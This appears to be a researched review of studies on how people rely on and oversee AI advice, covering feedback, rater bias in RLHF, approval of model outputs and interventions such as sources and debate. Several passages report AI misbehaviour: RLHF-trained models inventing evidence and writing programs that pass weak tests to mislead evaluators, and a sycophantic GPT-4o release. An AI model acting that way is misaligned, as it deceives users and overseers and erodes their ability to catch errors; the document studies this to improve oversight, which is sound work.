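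Jones and colleagues tested this account in Experiment 3 by replacing the conversation for half of the students with a single line stating which answer was correct. If people learn only the cue's validity, a good record should help this bare hint as much as it helps a chatbot. With feedback, a good record raised the chatbot's success by 46 percentage points and the hint's by 19. The researchers tested the difference in odds instead. A good record multiplied the odds of success by about eight for the chatbot and five for the hint, and this difference was far from significant. The result fits the cue-validity account, but it depends on comparing odds rather than percentage points, and it can't rule out that conversation adds something.

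Experiment 4 is harder to reconcile with the idea that only an adviser's record matters. Its 386 participants were adults recruited online, and 263 of them received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers, like GPT-5, had to defend assigned answers, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. An always-right record helped GPT-5 considerably more than a half-right one did (90% against 55%), but the record made no significant difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

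Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, or that human advisers may have undermined a good record with poor explanations. Even when they defended the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One human adviser, for example, claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

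Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the participant had agreed with the adviser from the start. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the averages were about 71% and 48%. The human advisers were untrained and often had to argue against their own view, so these results don't show how GPT-5 would compare with an expert.

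The language models' true arguments were more successful than their false ones only when people already felt confident. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the difference was about one point among people who were 50% confident in their initial answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. People who were confidently right resisted false arguments, but they didn't become warier of the assistant afterwards unless feedback confirmed that it had been wrong.

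### Judging an adviser by agreement

Earlier experiments found that people can sometimes recognise a good adviser without feedback. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 people made 500 quick judgements about which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from virtual advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time. Half the participants never learned which answers were right. The more accurate advisers still influenced them more (p = 0.01), although the difference in trust ratings was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

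Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people judge advisers by how often they agree with them. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. On a question with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The difference in agreement between two advisers is therefore 2a − 1 times the difference in their accuracy. The more often people are right themselves, the more they can learn about an adviser from agreement. They can learn more by giving extra weight to questions they feel sure about, if they are usually right when they feel sure.

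Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people get to know two advisers and then choose between them. Some judged dots, and others judged whether historical events happened before or after a given date:

| Task | Own accuracy | Agreement with better and worse adviser | Questions with each | Chose better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, no feedback | 71% | 62.6% and 54.2% | 60 | 57% |
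| Dates, no feedback | 59% | 55.4% and 51.6% | 15 | 45% |
| Dates, with feedback | 59% | 55.4% and 51.6% | 15 | 67% |

In the dots task, the better adviser agreed with people about five more times than the other adviser over 60 questions, and people slightly preferred the better one. In the dates task, the expected difference was only about half a question out of 15, so it is unsurprising that people showed no significant preference until they received feedback.

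The questions used by Jones and colleagues gave people even less evidence of whether the assistant was reliable. Participants were right about half the time, so 2a − 1 was close to zero. The researchers also chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right assistant agreed with the two correct answers and the always-wrong assistant with the two incorrect ones, so each agreed twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, participants could tell the assistants apart only by the quality of their arguments.

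Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have blocked learning from agreement. In ordinary use, people probably know more about many of the subjects they ask about. A nurse whose assistant kept getting common drug doses wrong would soon notice without being told. The experiments therefore show what happens when people have no reliable knowledge to compare the advice with, such as when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

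People can also trust an unreliable model because it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each person saw predictions from one of three models. All three were right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but one matched 40% of the confident predictions that most people made, another 70% and the third 100%. Without feedback, people who had seen more agreement followed the model more on later cases, including when it was wrong. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. People's reliance then depended mainly on that figure rather than on agreement.

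The formula also assumes that the adviser answers independently. A language model that adopts the user's guess, as in the Canberra example, will agree with the user whether the guess is right or wrong. Jaquiery and Yeung tested a similar case by having people choose between an accurate adviser and one whose answers stayed close to their own. People chose the accurate adviser about half the time without feedback and 83% of the time with it.

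### Outcomes that come late or never

Lu and Yin point out that some outcomes take years to appear, such as the return on a long-term investment, and some never do. A college that follows a model's advice to reject an applicant can't find out how that applicant would have done. Even a visible outcome may have several causes. Someone who doesn't get a job after using a chatbot's cover letter can't tell whether the letter was the reason.

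Judging responses one at a time makes this harder, because the user has no second answer that might disagree with the first. Suppose a user asks 100 questions and learns whether five of the answers were right. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting all five right, and one that is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance. Five correct answers are therefore some evidence that the user has the better assistant, but only weak evidence about the other 95 answers, especially if those concern different subjects. Jones and colleagues compared assistants that were always right with ones that were always wrong, so four outcomes were enough to tell them apart.

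Programmers often get feedback within seconds, when code fails to run or a test fails. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends that students learn to check AI output independently, for example with tests and measurements. It also cites research by Prather and colleagues in which stronger beginners could ignore poor suggestions, while struggling students followed them further off course. Quick feedback helps only people who can interpret it, and a program can pass every test and still contain a fault that the tests don't cover.

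People may also be able to spot errors in a diagram without outside help. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used AI to generate diagrams, with errors introduced in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

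### Do experienced users judge better?

In the study by Jones and colleagues, the five conversations took place in a single session, and in Experiment 1 they lasted just over a minute on average. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers. All the results without feedback come from students at one US university, because everyone in the online sample who received advice saw the correct answers. The models also had instructions to persuade, build rapport and never change their answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot might back down when a user objects. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has many more chances to notice its errors, but may also get used to accepting its answers.

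Few studies have followed the same users long enough to show whether they learn that an assistant is unreliable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which surveyed users only once, calls for research on how trust changes with repeated use. It also found that some people who said they verified everything had accepted summaries uncritically, so asking users whether they have become more careful may not be enough.

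*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how people relied on an AI assistant for multiple-choice science questions, and found little difference between those who used AI more and less often. Overreliance ranged from 27% to 30% across these groups, and underreliance from 41% to 45%. But frequent users may have gained their experience on other tasks, and the study did not track whether people's reliance changed as they gained experience.

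Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, show that experienced users supervise it differently from new users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the assistant work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This could mean that experienced users' trust is better calibrated, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. The experienced group may also leave out people who stopped using the tool because it worked badly for them.

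Knowing the subject seems to help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still reached a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

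## What this means for people who rate or approve model output

Raters and approvers judge model output on behalf of others. Raters compare or score responses, and developers use their judgments to train models, so a rater's mistake can affect how a model answers everyone. Approvers decide whether an output takes effect, as when a programmer accepts a change to a company's software or a clerk sends a letter that a model drafted. An approver's mistake lets one faulty output through.

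### How ratings become a training signal

Developers often train models on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. Raters choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each response a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point.

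The scores usually relate to the choices through this formula, where r is a response's score:

- probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters choose A half the time, A and B get the same score. If they choose A 60% of the time, A scores about 0.41 higher. In the idealised training process analysed by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the scores then change the model's behaviour as follows:

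- odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a model words half of its answers confidently and hedges the other half. Raters can't tell which answers are wrong, but they choose the confident wording 60% of the time. Right and wrong answers with the same wording then get the same score, so training doesn't discourage errors. With a β of 5, training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 88%. If 30% of the confident answers and 10% of the hedged ones are wrong, the overall error rate rises from 20% to 28% because raters preferred the style that came with more errors.

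Raters do penalise flaws they can see. Suppose they compare responses that agree with a user's mistake to responses that correct it. They choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The correcting responses still get a higher average score, because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preferences in the other nine.

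Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

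### Wen's experiment and the dispute about it

The best-known test of whether RLHF makes models more misleading is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

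The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' responses. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people wrote in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
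|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but it raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one setting, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. Carelessness does not explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

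It is less clear that ordinary RLHF caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. They found that during training the software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good.

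Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they tried this only with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they cut the same text again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the missing text can't explain everything. The original study's first author told them that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, though those judges had other aids.

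The human measurements still show that people can find one model's wrong answers much more convincing than another's. The replication suggests when training is likely to make wrong answers more convincing. A rater who can't check an answer against the passage has much the same limitation as the reward model that wasn't given the passage.

### Do people still rate flattery higher?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. It endorsed users' doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem by weakening the main reward signal. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so its account doesn't isolate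 the effect of the ratings. The ratings also came from ordinary users, whose feedback Chandna and colleagues consider importantly different from that of hired annotators.

Newer experiments confirm that people often rate agreeable responses higher. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2,405 people who either imagined being in a conflict with someone or discussed a real one from their past. Participants rated responses that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than responses that didn't. When the model took their side, they also trusted it more and became more certain they were right. Some called a model "objective" when it merely echoed their view.

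The study did not include a neutral response for comparison, so some of the difference may arise because people dislike disapproval. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, so taking the participant's side may sometimes have been correct.

People can also prefer a flattering assistant without thinking its advice is more useful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.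 A single vote for the better response would not show which of these reasons a rater had.

More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose from critical to neutral or affirming responses and fell once they became sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ratings below are out of 5, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer:

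| Instructions to the model | Accuracy under pressure | Result in the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Trust 3.73, satisfaction 3.76 |
| None | 59.6% | Trust 4.26, satisfaction 4.41 |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 44.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

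The version that was most accurate under pressure received the lowest ratings, but the two flattering versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. People may have disliked the most accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

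Preference data collected for training show a weaker pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user. They also had it judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

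| Dataset | Raters | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreeing with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured correcting them. How developers collect ratings may matter as much as any general human preference for flattery, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

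Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake in it. They suggest using separate raters, but have not tested whether this helps. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played down those values.

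### Approving outputs that are mostly right

An approver usually sees far fewer errors than participants in an experiment do. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 75% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, the same rates as people who saw a reasoning trace in the exam study.

- right outputs accepted: 950 × 0.75 = 712.5
- wrong outputs accepted: 50 × 0.54 = 27
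- share of accepted outputs that are wrong: 27 ÷ 739.5 = 3.7%
- share of all outputs rejected: 260.5 ÷ 1,000 = 26%

Review lowers the error rate only from 5% to 3.7%, and the reviewer rejects about ten right outputs for every wrong one they catch. Even if we ignore the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile only if approving a wrong output does at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer would reject about 54 right outputs for every wrong one they caught.

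Becoming more suspicious or more trusting doesn't help much. The table keeps the reviewer's discrimination the same (d' of 0.57) and changes only their acceptance bias:

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Errors among accepted outputs | All outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 50% | 28% | 2.9% | 51% |
| As in the exam study | 75% | 54% | 3.7% | 26% |
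| More trusting | 95% | 86% | 4.5% | 5% |

Real reviewers may do much better than the participants in the exam study, who were high school graduates judging problems that most of them couldn't solve. An engineer or lawyer may know the subject, have an hour instead of a few minutes, and be able to run the code or open the cited case. But the programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also had expertise and could run the code, and they still accepted about 30% of the wrong programs even before the model was trained with RLHF.

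Real reviewers could do worse than the participants in the exam study, because half of the answers in that study were wrong and errors in real work may be much rarer. In visual search tasks such as screening luggage, psychologists have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A reviewer who has just approved fifty good outputs may expect the next one to be good too, and their results may move toward those in the last row of the table. At that level, they would catch only 14% of the errors. They would also reject very little, so the process would run smoothly and might appear to be working well.

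### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 14 of the Act, in the Council of the European Union's text, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override that output.

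These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

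Awareness of automation bias may achieve little on its own, because a reviewer who learns about it could just become more suspicious and reject half of everything, as in the first row of the table. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can describe the bias in its manual, but the employer using the system decides how many cases an overseer must clear in an hour.

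For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires more than awareness. Article 14(5), as reproduced by DATUREX GmbH, forbids acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities may be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

### Tests, records and second reviewers

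The calculation above describes one person reading an output without help, but organisations can arrange oversight differently. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' mistakes only because better checks existed. Three to five readers with no time limit settled the right answers to the reading questions. Each program had to pass an average of 34 tests, whereas people in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 per program.

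A good test can lower the error rate more than two reviewers can, while rejecting far fewer outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a hypothetical test that catches 80% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one would lower the error rate to 1.0% and reject only 4% of all outputs. Two independent reviewers like the one in the exam study would lower it to 2.7% and reject 45% if both had to approve. But tests can miss errors too. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set.

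A second reviewer helps less if they make the same mistakes as the first. If both find the same invented statistic convincing, the second approval adds no evidence that it is real. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree doesn't remove it. A second reviewer is more useful if they have different knowledge or consult a different source.

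Testers' objections must also be able to change the decision to release a model. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

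Records can give reviewers feedback they would otherwise lack. If an organisation later checks a random sample of outputs, both accepted and rejected, it can estimate how many right and wrong outputs its reviewers accepted. Complaints alone would miss errors that nobody noticed. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors, which is only enough to estimate the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept to within about 20 percentage points.

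## Measures that have been tested to correct reliance

Almost anything that makes people more suspicious of a model will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers. A useful measure lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than it lowers acceptance of right ones, which means it raises discrimination (d').

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a path to the exit, and a model answers yes. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person still has to search for a valid path, because one may exist.

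Someone who can recognise every right answer, and solves the problem alone whenever the model is wrong, will have an accuracy of

- a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Together they reach 82%, so even a poor model helps a little if its answers are easy to check. The example assumes that the person is also right 80% of the time on the questions the model gets wrong, but those questions may be harder than the rest.

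By this argument, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to help with a single decision. A model's drawing of a path shows that the path exists, even if the model found it some other way. Conversely, highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive may be faithful without showing whether the review is positive.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations from AI systems. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, people and AI together either did not outperform the better of the two, or did so equally well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

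According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. Another study in the review found that showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong; for example, a study's location was given as Alberta instead of Scotland. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the model's answer, and the third had a justification written by a model. People with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the full article, and faster. People with the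 justification were also fast but missed more errors.

The justifications misled people even though the model that wrote them had the article and sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Readers can check an answer against a paragraph from the source, whereas a justification gives them another text they have to trust. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be the better aid for more complex answers, such as an article's main finding.

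Showing people evidence they can check doesn't always change how much they rely on a model. In an experiment with 26 people, *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. People reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not change significantly (p = 0.31). An experiment this small could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

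### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources also make checking cheaper, if people open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both, and participants weren't told which answers were correct. The d' values follow from the published rates:

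| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (About half do.)

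Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Explanations raised acceptance of both, though the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to 11 points). Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7, which undid most of the reduction that sources had produced for wrong answers.

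People opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When they did open one, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. The sources were generally accurate, but people still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening one, compared with 76% when they opened none. They accepted 82% of the right answers after opening a source and 75% when they didn't. People chose whether to open sources, so part of these differences may be because those who did were more careful.

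*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also found low use of links. People clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested, and about 12% on ChatGPT.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less believable anyway. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject if an interface pointed out contradictions.

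Asking the model more questions seemed to help little. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using prompts such as asking it to explain why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to a model's advice with 400 people. Participants first answered difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test by themselves. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right half the time, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

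- the answer with an explanation
- the same text with a reminder to verify it
- the same text with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an argument for the answer that never stated which option it was

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
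| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. The reminder was the exception, increasing the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was one of nine comparisons on the task, and each rate in the table is based on only about 87 judgements. The improvement in d' has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.0.

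Leaving the answer implicit reduced how often people followed bad advice by 19 percentage points and good advice by 8 points, so its value depends on how good the advice is. If more than about 70% of the advice that contradicts people is good, the measure prevents them from following good advice more often than bad advice. For highlighting, the threshold is about 56%.

These results didn't carry over to a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. When the answer was left implicit, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved more than halfway toward good estimates 45% of the time, compared with 80% when the advice was plain. For bad estimates, the figures were 45% and 61%. With implicit answers, people therefore no longer favoured good advice over bad, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their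 first answer. The reminder had no significant effect on appropriate reliance in this task.

The reminder places almost no burden on readers, but participants saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning attached to every answer. The reminder doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so any improvement must come from people examining the advice more closely.

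### Showing the model's uncertainty

Highlighting varies with the answer, but it may mark the wrong kind of uncertainty. Bo and colleagues highlighted words in pink if GPT-4o had assigned them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. A model may split its probability between "therefore" and "so" while assigning a high probability to a false date. Highlighting can then direct readers to harmless words and away from the error. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones.

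The wording of a response can express uncertainty about the answer as a whole. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, such wording helped readers when it matched the model's internal confidence. But that confidence is only a rough guide to which answers are right, so even readers who used it perfectly would have accepted many wrong ones.

A display of uncertainty can discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for the whole output, for individual words, and for relations within the answer. People who saw it for relations clicked on source links less than people who saw no uncertainty. One participant said the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. People who saw uncertainty for the whole output checked less when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is the pattern such a display should produce.

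### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept a model's answer, such as committing to their own answer first or waiting for the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test, used a simulated AI and questions about food. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

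Bo and colleagues had every participant answer before seeing the advice, which they acknowledge can itself be a form of cognitive forcing. Participants still followed 56% of the bad advice in its plain form. They might have followed more without this step, but the experiment had no group that skipped it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

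People who identified assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those who considered changes overlooked them most often (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who did neither exercise. The paper's claim that identifying assumptions reduced overreliance therefore rests mainly on a comparison with considering changes, which may have increased overreliance. Participants nevertheless rated considering changes as more helpful.

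A regression in the same paper appears to show that identifying assumptions more than halved the odds of judging the work correctly. It also appears to show that people did better on the tasks with errors, although the raw results show the opposite. Both findings would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded correct judgements as incorrect. In that case, the regression would suggest that identifying assumptions worked better than no exercise, but the simple comparison doesn't confirm this.

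Results from other settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps increased automation bias. Someone who lacks the knowledge to find an error may use a compulsory pause to find reasons to accept the answer.

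### Critiques and debates between models

A second model can supply some of the missing knowledge by criticising the first model's answer, as in the two-sided explanations of the exam study. Helping a person who has already seen an answer is difficult. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, describes this as especially a problem when the judges know that the AI is usually right.

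In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Because the judge must choose one of the two answers, a general tendency to accept what models say can't favour the wrong one. But the method works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

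Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between people who could read a text hidden from the judges helped the judges more than a single adviser did.

The newest large test with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected judgements from 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing claims over three turns of up to 100 words. In another condition, a single copy defended one claim, which could be true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. Everyone chose between the two claims before and after:

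| Condition | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote among judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

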